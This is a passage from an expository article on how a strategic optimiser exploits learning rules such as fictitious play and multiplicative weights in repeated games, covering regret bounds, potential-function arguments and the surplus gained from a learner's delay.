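| Habit | What the opponent plays | Rounds the optimiser may fail to win |
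|---|---|---|
| Myopic best response | The best response to the optimiser's last action | At most $n+1$ |
| Gambler's fallacy | The best response to the optimiser's least-used action | Fewer than $3n$ |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | The same action after a win, the next one in a fixed order after a loss | At most $2n^2-2n+1$ |
| Follow-the-leader | The action with the best past total | Of order $3^n + n^4\log(nT)$ |
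| Highest average payoff | The action with the best average over the rounds in which the opponent used it | Of order $4^n + n^4\log(nT)$ |

Here $n$ is the number of actions. The bound for win-stay, lose-shift assumes that the opponent also shifts after a tie, and it is lower if the opponent stays. Each round that the optimiser fails to win reduces its surplus by at most 2 compared with a win, so with $L$ such rounds its surplus is at least $T-2L$.

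The gambler's fallacy is the belief that an event which hasn't happened for a while is overdue. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimiser can exploit an opponent with this belief. It plays rock, paper and scissors in the first three rounds. Scissors is the only unused action when round 3 begins, so the opponent plays rock to beat it. In rounds 4 to 6 the optimiser plays paper, scissors and rock. Rock is the most overdue action in round 6, so the opponent plays paper, and the optimiser learns that paper beats rock. It then plays rock and paper in rounds 7 and 8, which leaves scissors overdue again. From round 9 onwards the optimiser always plays paper, and the opponent loses every round because it keeps playing rock to beat the overdue scissors.

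Predicting the opponent is the easier half of the problem. The optimiser can list every possible combination of payoff matrix and tie-breaking order, predict the opponent's next move by majority vote, and then delete every combination that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the list. With three actions there are $3^9 \times 6 = 118{,}098$ combinations, so the optimiser makes at most 16 mistakes. The method is far too slow for larger games, since six actions give about $10^{20}$ combinations. Blum and Dutz therefore design a faster method for each habit.

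An optimiser that can predict its opponent's next move can still lose if it doesn't know which action beats that move. Blum and Dutz construct a six-action game in which the optimiser picks a payoff matrix that fits everything it has seen and plays the best response according to that matrix. It predicts every move correctly and expects to win every round, but it repeats a cycle of one tie followed by two losses forever. It never discovers the error because it never sees a payoff and the opponent's moves continue to fit the wrong matrix.

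The optimiser solves this by making the opponent reveal the winning replies. Against follow-the-leader, it plays its first action once, the second 3 times, the third 9 times and so on. Each run is long enough to outweigh everything before it, so the opponent eventually plays a reply that beats the current action. With ten actions this takes 29,525 rounds, hence the $3^n$ in the table. The optimiser then estimates the payoffs well enough to predict the leader, and each wrong prediction rules out some of the remaining possibilities. If the opponent looks only at the last $m$ rounds, a run of $m$ repetitions is enough, and the bound falls to order $nm + n^4\log(nm)$.

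Some deterministic opponents are safe from this kind of optimiser only because it doesn't know the payoffs. An opponent who always plays the same action never reveals what beats that action. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who plays the *worst* reply to the last move behaves exactly like one who plays the best reply in a version with wins and losses swapped, so an optimiser who can't tell which version it is playing can't guarantee an average payoff above zero. An optimiser who knew the payoffs would beat both opponents in every round.

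People follow such habits only loosely. Blum and Dutz cite a rock-paper-scissors experiment in which players were more likely to repeat an action after winning with it, and more likely to move to the next action in the sequence after losing. An optimiser facing these players would win more often than it lost, but not every round. Experts may not have these tendencies. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, point to penalty kicks in football, a form of matching pennies, as one of the few games in which researchers have found professionals using minimax strategies.

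### A strategic player against fictitious play

Follow-the-leader has an older name in economics, fictitious play. Each player assumes that the other draws its moves at random with the frequencies seen so far, and plays a best response to those frequencies. This is the same rule because dividing each move's past total payoff by the number of rounds doesn't change which move ranks first. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players follow the rule in a two-player zero-sum game, the worst-case payoff of each player's average strategy approaches the value of the game (*Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, 2022).

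Robinson's theorem gives the learner no guarantee against an optimiser who doesn't follow the rule. In the matching pennies table above, both players show heads half the time, so both average strategies are optimal, but the learner still loses every round.

Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010), in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*, show how to plan such an attack when each player has two actions. One of their examples is this zero-sum game, with the optimiser's payoffs:

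| | Learner: 1 | Learner: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Optimiser: 2 | 2 | −2 |

The optimiser's max-min strategy is to play action 1 with probability 4/7, which earns the value of the game, $2/7$ (about 0.29) per round. If the learner remembers only the last two rounds, the optimiser can repeat the sequence 1, 1, 2. The learner then plays 1 after two 1s and 2 otherwise, so the optimiser earns 2, the largest payoff in the game, in every round.

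An optimiser can plan against a learner with a full memory even though the learner's history keeps growing. The learner's choice depends only on whether the optimiser has played action 1 more or less than 4/7 of the time. When the share is exactly 4/7, the learner rates its two actions equally and picks one at random. If the optimiser plays action 1 in four of the next seven rounds, the share returns to 4/7 and the situation repeats. The optimiser therefore only needs to choose one of the 35 possible orders of four 1s and three 2s.

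The order 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 earns an average of 0.5 in the first round, when the learner picks at random, and 2 in each of the other six. No order can do better, because 2 is the largest payoff and 0.5 is the most the optimiser can expect in the tied round. The average per round is $12.5/7$, or about 1.79, which is 1.5 above the value. Random tie-breaking slightly reduces the learner's loss, but the learner still loses a fixed amount per round.

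Munoz de Cote and Jennings attribute the weakness to the jump in the learner's best response at 4/7. Near that point, a tiny change in the history switches the learner completely from one action to the other, so the optimiser can move it back and forth at will.

Much depends on whether the learner replies before or after seeing the current move. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2023) studies an informed player against a version of fictitious play in which the opponent sees the current move before replying. It finds the informed player's best long-run mix by solving one linear program for each of the opponent's actions. In its example, which isn't zero-sum, the informed player earns 6 a round when both players use fictitious play, 7 by always playing its second action, and about 14.17 by playing that action in five rounds out of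 six. If it played that action any more often, the opponent would switch to a reply that is worse for the informed player.

The best mix the informed player could announce in advance earns the Stackelberg value. In a zero-sum game this equals the ordinary value, so playing that mix gains nothing beyond that value. In matching pennies, an opponent who includes the informed player's current move in its count before replying would win every round if the informed player alternated heads and tails.

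### The deception bonus in random games

A learner is *count-based* if its next mixed strategy depends only on how many times the optimiser has played each action. Follow-the-leader and many randomised rules are count-based. Ahmadi and colleagues define the *deception bonus* against such a learner as the payoff of the best sequence of actions minus $T$ times the Stackelberg value. In a zero-sum game, this is the surplus of the best sequence.

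The bonus is zero if one of the learner's actions is best whatever the optimiser does, because follow-the-leader then always plays that action. To see what is typical, Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and computed the bonus against follow-the-leader in 500 games for each setting. In zero-sum games with three actions each, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, as expected if the learner loses a fixed amount per round. Over 25 rounds, it grew with the number of actions. In random games that weren't zero-sum, it stayed low.

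With more actions, the optimiser seems more likely to have a very good reply to whatever the learner plays. The largest of $n$ independent payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 averages $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for three actions and 0.82 for ten. This is only a rough guide, since the learner doesn't choose its columns at random. The learner is also less likely to have a single action that holds the optimiser to the value of the game. Such an action exists in 30% of random three-by-three games, but in only about one in 10,000 random ten-by-ten games.

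These figures assume that the optimiser finds the best sequence, which is feasible in small games, but the general problem against follow-the-leader is NP-hard.

### Regret limits the surplus

A learner's regret, its shortfall against its best single action in hindsight, limits what the optimiser can gain. A *no-regret rule* has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, whatever the opponent does. Its regret per round therefore tends to zero, though the total may still grow.

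No deterministic learning rule is no-regret in matching pennies. An optimiser who simulates the rule can predict each move and win every round, so the learner's total payoff after $T$ rounds is $-T$. Against the same moves by the optimiser, the totals for always playing heads and always playing tails sum to zero, so the better of them is at least 0 and the learner's regret is at least $T$.

In a zero-sum game, regret and surplus are tied together by simple arithmetic. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the optimiser's and learner's mixed strategies in round $t$, and let $\bar x$ be the average of the optimiser's strategies. If the learner had played action $j$ throughout, it would have lost $T(\bar x^\top M)_j$ in total. Its best single action would have lost the smallest of these amounts, so

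$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top M y_t \;-\; T\min_j\,(\bar x^\top M)_j .$$

The sum is the optimiser's total payoff. Subtracting $TV$ from that total gives the surplus, and therefore

$$\text{surplus} = \text{regret} - T\Big(V - \min_j\,(\bar x^\top M)_j\Big).$$

The bracket is the amount per round by which the optimiser's average play falls short of the value against a best response. It can't be negative, because $V$ is the most any mixed strategy can guarantee, and it is zero exactly when the average is a max-min strategy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe the identity as a budget, in which the learner's regret is the amount available to the optimiser and any drift of its average play away from max-min uses some of it up.

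The follow-the-leader example fits this. After 100 rounds the learner's regret is 100 and the optimiser has shown each side 50 times, so the bracket is zero and the surplus is 100. If an optimiser instead shows heads in all 100 rounds against a better learner, whose regret is 20, the bracket is 1 and the surplus is −80, a loss for the optimiser.

Against a no-regret learner, the optimiser's total surplus over the value can never exceed the learner's regret, so it grows more slowly than $T$. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove this in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* for all games in which the two payoffs add up to a constant, and it holds even if the optimiser adapts to the learner's past moves. To keep a surplus as $T$ grows, the optimiser must also stay close to max-min play on average. If its average strategy guarantees a fixed amount less than the value, the loss grows in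 proportion to $T$ and eventually exceeds any regret the learner can have.

*Multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge, plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the action's total payoff so far and the step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner reacts. In matching pennies with a well-chosen step size, its regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln 2}$. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 118 pennies, or 0.012 a round, compared with 10,000 pennies for follow-the-leader. To break even or better, an optimiser must show heads between 49.4% and 50.6% of the time.

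This limit applies only to the average. The optimiser can show heads for certain in one round and tails in the next, as in the matching pennies table. It gains by showing each side when the learner's probabilities favour it.

The identity also explains why fictitious play is safe in a zero-sum game when the learner sees the optimiser's current move before choosing its own. The learner then plays the action that is best over all rounds so far, including the current one. By induction, it earns at least as much as its best single action would have earned, so its regret is never positive, and neither is the optimiser's surplus.

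Outside zero-sum games, the learner's regret no longer limits the optimiser's gain in this way, because that gain need not be the learner's loss. Deng and colleagues study *mean-based* learners, such as multiplicative weights, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. They construct games in which the optimiser earns more than the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round against every such learner, including those with no regret. This requires the learner to have at least three actions, because with two actions a no-regret rule holds the optimiser to the Stackelberg value plus an amount that grows more slowly than $T$.

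### Why randomising and smoothing help

An optimiser that knows the learner uses multiplicative weights can compute the learner's exact probabilities in every round, but not which action the learner will draw. In matching pennies, if the learner shows heads with probability $q$, the optimiser's best response earns $|2q-1|$ pennies on average, or 0.1 when $q = 0.45$. Except when there is a tie, follow-the-leader sets $q$ to 0 or 1, so the optimiser earns the full penny.

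Randomising isn't enough by itself. A learner that plays the leading action with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25 still favours the wrong action every round against the alternating sequence from the table, and loses half a penny per round on average. The learner's probabilities must also change only slightly in response to any single move by the optimiser.

In multiplicative weights, the step size $\eta$ controls how far one round moves the learner's play. If the learner's totals for heads and tails are equal and the optimiser shows heads, the heads total falls 2 points behind the tails total. With $\eta = 0.1$, the learner's probability of heads then drops from 0.5 to about 0.45, whereas follow-the-leader would switch entirely to tails.

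Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, treat multiplicative weights as one member of a larger family, follow-the-regularised-leader. A learner of this kind chooses the mixed strategy $y$ that maximises

$$\eta\, S^\top y - h(y),$$

where $S$ lists the past totals of its actions and $h$ is a penalty, usually lowest when $y$ spreads its probability evenly. Different penalties give different rules. With a very large $\eta$ the penalty hardly matters, and the learner becomes follow-the-leader. With a very small one, it stays near an even mix for a long time whatever happens.

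The regret of these rules is at most $A/\eta + B\eta T$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the game and the penalty. The first term is large when $\eta$ is small, because a cautious learner keeps playing bad actions for a while. The second is large when $\eta$ is large, because the optimiser can manipulate a learner that reacts strongly. A step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ balances the two, so the regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$.

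A learner who keeps the same step size however long the game lasts doesn't get this protection. The term $B\eta T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the learner can keep losing a small fixed amount per round. For example, suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$ in matching pennies. When the learner's totals are equal, the optimiser shows heads, which earns 0 on average, and then tails, which earns 0.1. That makes the totals equal again, so the optimiser can repeat this forever and gain about 0.05 a round.

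This protection depends on the learner's draws being unpredictable. Computer programs usually get random numbers from a deterministic generator that starts from a number called a seed. An optimiser that knows both the rule and the seed can compute each draw in advance, so in matching pennies it again wins a penny every round.

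## The best play against multiplicative weights and similar rules

A learner that uses multiplicative weights well can limit the optimiser's surplus but not always prevent it. The largest possible surplus is easiest to find in continuous time, where the players adjust at every instant instead of once a round. The optimiser can earn at least that much in ordinary rounds.

### Total payoff as the drop in a potential

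Let the learner have $m$ actions, and let $S_j(t)$ be its total payoff by time $t$ from always playing action $j$. Because $M$ lists the optimiser's payoffs, $S_j$ changes at the rate $-(x(t)^\top M)_j$. The learner plays

$$y_j(t) = \frac{e^{\eta S_j(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\eta S_k(t)}} .$$

This is *replicator dynamics*, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Differentiating it shows that an action's probability grows at a relative rate of $\eta$ times the gap between its current payoff and the learner's current average payoff.

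Assos and colleagues work out the optimiser's total payoff from a single function of the learner's totals, the potential

$$\Phi(S) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_j e^{\eta S_j} .$$

The slope of $\Phi$ in the direction $S_j$ is exactly $y_j$. By the chain rule, the potential therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_j y_j \frac{dS_j}{dt} = -\,x(t)^\top M y(t),$$

which is the optimiser's current payoff with the sign reversed. Integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

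$$\int_0^T x(t)^\top M y(t)\,dt = \Phi(S(0)) - \Phi(S(T)) .$$

The optimiser earns exactly the amount by which the potential falls. If the learner starts with all totals at zero, then $\Phi(S(0)) = \ln(m)/\eta$. The final totals are $S_j(T) = -T(\bar x^\top M)_j$, where $\bar x$ is the optimiser's average strategy, so the total payoff is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln m - \ln\sum_j e^{-\eta T(\bar x^\top M)_j}\Big].$$

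The optimiser's total payoff does not depend on the order of its moves, a property called path independence. In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 100$, suppose the optimiser shows heads for the first half of the game and tails for the second. The learner shifts towards tails in the first half, and the optimiser loses about 43 pennies. In the second half the learner still plays tails more often than heads, and the optimiser wins the 43 pennies back. Every other plan that shows each side half the time also ends at 0. Showing heads 55% of the time loses about 4.3 pennies, whatever the order.

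In continuous time, an optimiser therefore cannot profit by leading the learner away from its starting point and back, but it can profit if the learner starts away from equilibrium. Suppose the learner's initial totals make it show heads with probability 0.9. If the optimiser shows heads until that probability falls to 0.5 and then mixes evenly, the potential falls by $\ln(10/6)/\eta$, or about 5.1 pennies.

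### Finding the best constant strategy

Since only the average matters, the optimiser loses nothing by playing the same mixed strategy throughout. The best one minimises

$$\ln\sum_j e^{-\eta T(x^\top M)_j}$$

over all mixed strategies $x$. This function is convex, so it has no local minima that could trap a search, and standard methods find the answer.

Assos and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly moves the strategy part of the way towards the single action that improves the objective fastest. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis found that the original running-time estimate left out a factor of $(\eta T)^2$ in the curvature of the objective. Long games therefore need many more iterations than estimated, but the corrected running time is still polynomial in the game's size and length.

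### The cost of starting from an even mix

The simplest example has an optimiser with only one action. It pays the optimiser 0 if the learner picks its first action and 1 if the learner picks its second. The learner can hold the optimiser to 0 by always picking the first, so the value is 0. But multiplicative weights starts from an even mix and needs time to abandon the second action. With $\eta = 0.1$:

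| Time | Learner's probability of the second action | Optimiser's total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.80 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 5.66 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 6.86 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 6.93 |

The total approaches $\ln(2)/\eta = 6.93$. If the second action gave the optimiser only 0.1, the learner would take ten times as long to abandon it, so the total would approach the same value.

In continuous time, the optimiser's surplus is at most $\ln(m)/\eta$ in every game. The potential is a smoothed maximum of the learner's totals, so it is at least the largest total and exceeds it by at most $\ln(m)/\eta$. At the end of the game the largest total is $-T\min_j(\bar x^\top M)_j$, which is at least $-TV$. The optimiser's payoff equals the fall in the potential, which starts at $\ln(m)/\eta$ and ends no lower than $-TV$, so the payoff is at most $TV + \ln(m)/\eta$. The optimiser can earn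 at least $TV$ by playing a max-min strategy.

To see where a game falls in this range, suppose the optimiser plays a max-min strategy and $k$ of the learner's actions are best responses to it. Each of the others pays the optimiser $V + \delta_j$, with a gap $\delta_j > 0$. The payoff formula becomes

$$TV + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln m - \ln\Big(k + \sum_{\text{others}} e^{-\eta T\delta_j}\Big)\Big],$$

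and as $\eta T$ grows, the surplus approaches $\ln(m/k)/\eta$. If the game has several max-min strategies, the optimiser should choose one with as few best responses as possible, and $k$ stands for that smallest number.

This choice can matter a lot. One of Assos and colleagues' examples, in its smallest interesting size, has these payoffs to the optimiser:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
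| Optimiser: 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Optimiser: 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Optimiser: 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Optimiser: 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimiser: 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The value of the game is 1. Mixing the first three actions evenly guarantees it and leaves the learner four best responses, for a surplus of about 4.1 with $\eta = 0.1$. Mixing the last two evenly also guarantees it and leaves three best responses, for a surplus of about 6.9, though Assos and colleagues count only one. An equal blend of the two mixes is also a max-min strategy. The learner's only best response to it is action 6, so the surplus rises to $\ln(6)/\eta$, or about 17.9. Blending max-min strategies never lowers the surplus here, because an action is a best response to the blend only if it is a best response to every strategy in it.

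### When every action is a best response

The figure $\ln(m/k)/\eta$ is only a lower bound on what the best constant strategy earns in a long game. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that the optimiser can sometimes gain an amount of order $1/\eta$ even when $k = m$ and this figure is zero.

For example, suppose the optimiser can either pass, for a payoff of 0, or take a gamble that wins 9 if the learner picks its first action and loses 1 if the learner picks its second. The learner can hold the optimiser to an expected payoff of 0 by picking the first action at most 10% of the time. Passing is the optimiser's max-min strategy, but it always earns 0, and both of the learner's actions are best responses to it.

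But at first the learner picks its first action half the time, so the gamble is worth 4. With $\eta = 0.1$, the optimiser can earn about 3.7 in total by gambling for about 2.2 units of time, until the learner's probability falls to 10%, and then passing for the rest of the game. By path independence, it would earn the same over 100 units of time by gambling with probability 0.022 throughout.

An exact formula covers all these cases. For any numbers $a_j$,

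$$-\ln\sum_j e^{-a_j} = \min_y\Big[\sum_j y_j a_j - H(y)\Big],$$

where $H(y) = -\sum_j y_j\ln y_j$ is the entropy of the mixed strategy $y$. Entropy is 0 for a single action and $\ln m$ for an even mix. Setting $a_j = \eta T(x^\top M)_j$ and exchanging the maximum over $x$ with the minimum over $y$, as in the minimax theorem, turns the optimiser's best total into

$$\frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \min_y\Big[T\max_x x^\top M y - \frac{H(y)}{\eta}\Big].$$

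Call a learner's strategy *safe* if it holds the optimiser to the value. If $y$ is safe, the maximum over $x$ is $V$. If it isn't, the maximum is larger, and in a long game multiplying by $T$ rules $y$ out. The surplus therefore never exceeds

$$\frac{\ln m - H^*}{\eta},$$

where $H^*$ is the largest entropy of any safe strategy, and it approaches this amount as $\eta T$ grows. A learner whose safe strategy is close to an even mix starts near the right place and loses little. In the gamble, the safe strategy nearest to even is 10% and 90%, with an entropy of 0.325, so the surplus is $(0.693 - 0.325)/0.1$, or 3.7. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors the even mix is itself safe, and the surplus is 0.

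### From continuous time to ordinary rounds

In ordinary rounds, the learner keeps the same probabilities for a whole round, so it reacts slightly late. Against a constant strategy, the learner's play only improves over time, so the optimiser benefits from the delay. Assos and colleagues show that a constant strategy always earns at least as much in rounds as in continuous time. In the example with a single optimiser action, the optimiser earns 7.18 over 100 rounds, compared with 6.93 in continuous time.

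The same holds when the optimiser varies its play. In each round it earns the slope of the potential at the start of the round times the change in the learner's totals. Because the potential is convex, it never falls by more than this amount, so the optimiser earns the whole fall in the potential plus a non-negative bonus. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the best plan in rounds beats the best plan in continuous time by at most $\eta T/2$. A constant strategy may collect very little of this bonus, and an optimiser can do better by alternating its moves.

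The optimiser doesn't need to randomise either. If a max-min strategy plays each of three actions a third of the time and the game has 100 rounds, the optimiser can play the actions 34, 33 and 33 times, in any order. The learner's final totals are then almost the same as under the mixed strategy, and the potential falls by almost the same amount. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, with payoffs between −1 and 1, an optimiser playing this way loses at most one point, relative to the continuous-time total, for each action that the max-min strategy uses.

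### Why the game must be zero-sum

The potential records the learner's payoff, and it gives the optimiser's payoff only because one is the negative of the other. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) shows how easily path independence fails without this relation. In one example, the optimiser can train or harvest, and the learner has two actions. When the optimiser trains, it gets 0, and the learner gets 1 for playing its second action. When the optimiser harvests, it gets 1 if the learner plays its second action, and the learner gets 0 whichever action it plays.

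With $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 100$, the optimiser's best play is to train for about 19.5 units of time and then harvest until the end, which earns about 70.5. Harvesting first and then training, for the same amount of time each, earns only about 40. The best constant strategy earns about 57.4.

### Other smoothed rules

The argument extends to follow-the-regularised-leader rules with other penalties $h$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis replace the potential with

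$$\Phi(S) = \frac{1}{\eta}\max_y\big[\eta S^\top y - h(y)\big].$$

The potential's slope in the direction $S_j$ is again the learner's probability $y_j$, so the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The optimiser's continuous-time payoff is the fall in the potential, and a constant strategy is optimal. The best total lies between $TV$ and $TV + (h_{\max} - h_{\min})/\eta$, where $h_{\max}$ and $h_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values of the penalty. Multiplicative weights has the penalty $h(y) = -H(y)$, for which $h_{\max} - h_{\min} = \ln m$.

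The exact limit generalises in the same way. As the game gets longer, the surplus approaches $(h^* - h_{\min})/\eta$, where $h^*$ is the lowest penalty of any safe strategy.

### How fast the learner drops bad actions

A penalty is *steep* if its slope becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. A learner with a steep penalty never drops an action completely. Multiplicative weights uses a steep penalty, and the Tsallis penalty with parameter $1/2$, which sums $2y_j - 2\sqrt{y_j}$ over the learner's actions, is also steep. The Euclidean penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, is *non-steep*, and a learner that uses it drops a bad action after a finite time.

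In the game where the optimiser has a single action, with $\eta = 0.1$, the learner's probability of its bad action falls as follows:

| Penalty | Time 10 | Time 20 | Time 50 | Time 100 | Optimiser's total by time 100 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Tsallis, 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

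The Euclidean learner's probability falls linearly and reaches zero at time 10. Under multiplicative weights it falls exponentially. The Tsallis learner's probability falls faster than under multiplicative weights at first, but later it falls only like $1/t^2$, and the optimiser is still collecting a noticeable amount after time 100.

This comparison favours the Euclidean penalty because all three learners use the same step size, and with many actions a Euclidean learner needs a much smaller one to keep its regret low. Suppose a learner has 100 actions, one of them safe, and plays 10,000 rounds with payoffs between −1 and 1. If each learner uses the step size that minimises its standard regret bound, the continuous-time surplus is at most about 150 against multiplicative weights and about 500 against the Euclidean rule.

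Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also ask how much a learner must lose before it gets within $\epsilon$ of its best response. They conclude that the loss stays finite for the Euclidean penalty but grows like $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for multiplicative weights, because that learner takes longer and longer to remove the remaining probability from its bad actions. This growth depends on the optimiser alternating its moves and continuing to gain while the learner adjusts. In continuous time, an optimiser with a fixed max-min strategy can't gain more than $\ln(m)/\eta$, however small $\epsilon$ is.

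### The inverse-rate law

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call the surplus from a fixed max-min strategy *passive*, because the optimiser simply waits while the learner finds its best responses. In continuous time it equals

$$\sum_{\text{bad } j}\delta_j\int_0^T y_j(t)\,dt ,$$

where the sum runs over the actions that are not best responses. The learner takes a time of order $1/(\eta\delta_j)$ to abandon action $j$, and the action costs it $\delta_j$ per unit of time until then. The gap cancels, so each bad action contributes an amount of order $1/\eta$. In the long run, the total is of order $N/\eta$, where $N = m-k$ is the number of bad actions. This is the *inverse-rate law*, and it holds in ordinary rounds as well.

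The constants hidden in this law depend on the game and the penalty, so the surplus isn't literally proportional to $N$. For multiplicative weights, if all the gaps are equal, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis' bounds say that the surplus approaches a figure between

$$\frac{N}{m\eta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N}{k\eta} .$$

With one best response and 100 bad actions, that means a surplus anywhere from about $1/\eta$ to $100/\eta$. The exact figure is $\ln(101)/\eta$, or about $4.6/\eta$, which is less than seven times the surplus from a single bad action. The law's other two predictions are more useful. Halving the step size doubles the eventual surplus, and passive surplus is zero when the learner has no bad actions. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of the second, since all three of the learner's actions are equally good when the optimiser mixes evenly.

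Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis checked these predictions by simulating learners with the Euclidean, entropy and Tsallis penalties, where the entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights. The step size was $T^{-\beta}$, with five values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimiser's max-min strategy earned exactly nothing in every case. A second game had these payoffs to the optimiser:

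| | Learner: 1 | Learner: 2 | Learner: 3 | Learner: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimiser: 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimiser: 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An even mix of the three rows gives the optimiser 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 against the learner's four actions, so the last two are bad for the learner. The surplus was positive and grew as the step size shrank, both in this game and in a random game with 30 actions per player, played for 10,000 rounds. In both games, the fixed strategy's payoff was lowest against the Euclidean learner, as expected from the comparison at equal step sizes. The simulations use the same equations as the theorems, so they show the size of the effect in particular games but not whether real opponents behave this way.

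The potential formula gives the same pattern without a simulation. In the three-by-four game above, a learner using multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.01$ loses about 69 over 10,000 rounds. With $\eta = 0.0001$ it loses about 2,140, because its mix is still nearly even at the end.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also simulated learners that see only the payoff of the action they played. In the two games with bad actions, the median surplus over 500 runs of 5,000 rounds again grew as the step size shrank. Part of that surplus arose because, to keep gathering information, these learners picked an action at random instead of following their rule in a small share of rounds. In the three-by-four game, the share was about 2.5%, which by itself gives the optimiser a surplus of about 31 over 5,000 rounds, whatever the step size.

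### A step size that shrinks during the game

The inverse-rate law assumes that the learner fixes its step size before the game starts. Many learners don't know how long the game will last, so they reduce the step size as they go, for example in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that with this kind of decreasing step size, the passive surplus against multiplicative weights stays below a constant however long the game lasts. It grows like $\sqrt T$ when the learner fixes $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$ in advance.

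The difference comes from the early rounds, when a learner with a shrinking step size takes large steps and quickly abandons its bad actions. In the game where the optimiser has only one action, a learner with step size $1/\sqrt{t+1}$ after $t$ rounds loses about 2.2 in total, while a learner with a constant step size of 0.01, the right order of magnitude for 10,000 rounds, loses about 69.

The same is true of the Euclidean penalty, but a Tsallis penalty with a slowly shrinking tail can remove the protection. With parameter $1/2$ and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the upper bound on the passive surplus grows like $\ln T$.

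A shrinking step size doesn't protect the learner from an optimiser who changes its strategy during the game. In the gambling example, how strongly the learner favours its first action depends on the current step size multiplied by the total cost of the gambles so far. As the step size falls, the old gambles count for less, so the optimiser can add new ones without making the learner more cautious. With the step size $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, the optimiser can take the equivalent of about nine gambles spread over 10,000 rounds and earn about 17. In a game 100 times as long, it can earn about ten times as much.

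## Gaining from the learner's delay by alternating moves

In continuous time, an optimiser earns nothing in matching pennies against a learner that uses multiplicative weights, because both of the learner's actions are best responses to the optimiser's even mix. When the game is played in rounds, the optimiser can win because the learner cannot change its probabilities during a round. The gain an optimiser makes from this delay by varying its play is called *active surplus*.

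### Matching pennies round by round

The table follows the earlier example of a learner with a fixed step size of 0.1, against which the optimiser alternates heads and tails.

| Round | Learner's total for heads | Learner's total for tails | Learner's probability of heads | Optimiser shows | Optimiser's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | heads | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0.450 | tails | +0.0997 |
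| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | heads | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0.450 | tails | +0.0997 |

In every even round the optimiser earns

$$\frac{e^{\eta}-e^{-\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}} = \tanh\eta ,$$

so its average is $\tanh(\eta)/2$ per round, as Assos and colleagues show. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 498 pennies with $\eta = 0.1$ and about 50 with $\eta = 0.01$.

A learner that adjusted continuously would lose nothing overall. While the optimiser showed heads, the learner would drift from 50% heads to 45%, and the optimiser would lose about 0.05, which it would recover by showing tails as the learner drifted back. But when the learner adjusts only between rounds, it plays 50% heads throughout the first round, so the optimiser loses nothing, and 45% throughout the second, so the optimiser wins 0.1. The delay therefore gains the optimiser about 0.05 per round.

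No other plan does better than alternating in this game. Suppose the optimiser has shown heads $k$ more times than tails. If it shows heads once more, it loses $\tanh(k\eta)$, and it gains $\tanh((k+1)\eta)$ from the tails that later cancels this move. The net gain is largest at $k=0$ because tanh flattens as it rises, so the optimiser should always return to equal counts before showing heads again.

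If the step size is very large, $\tanh\eta$ is close to 1, so the optimiser earns about half a penny a round. The learner is then practically using follow-the-leader with random tie-breaking.

### When alternating works

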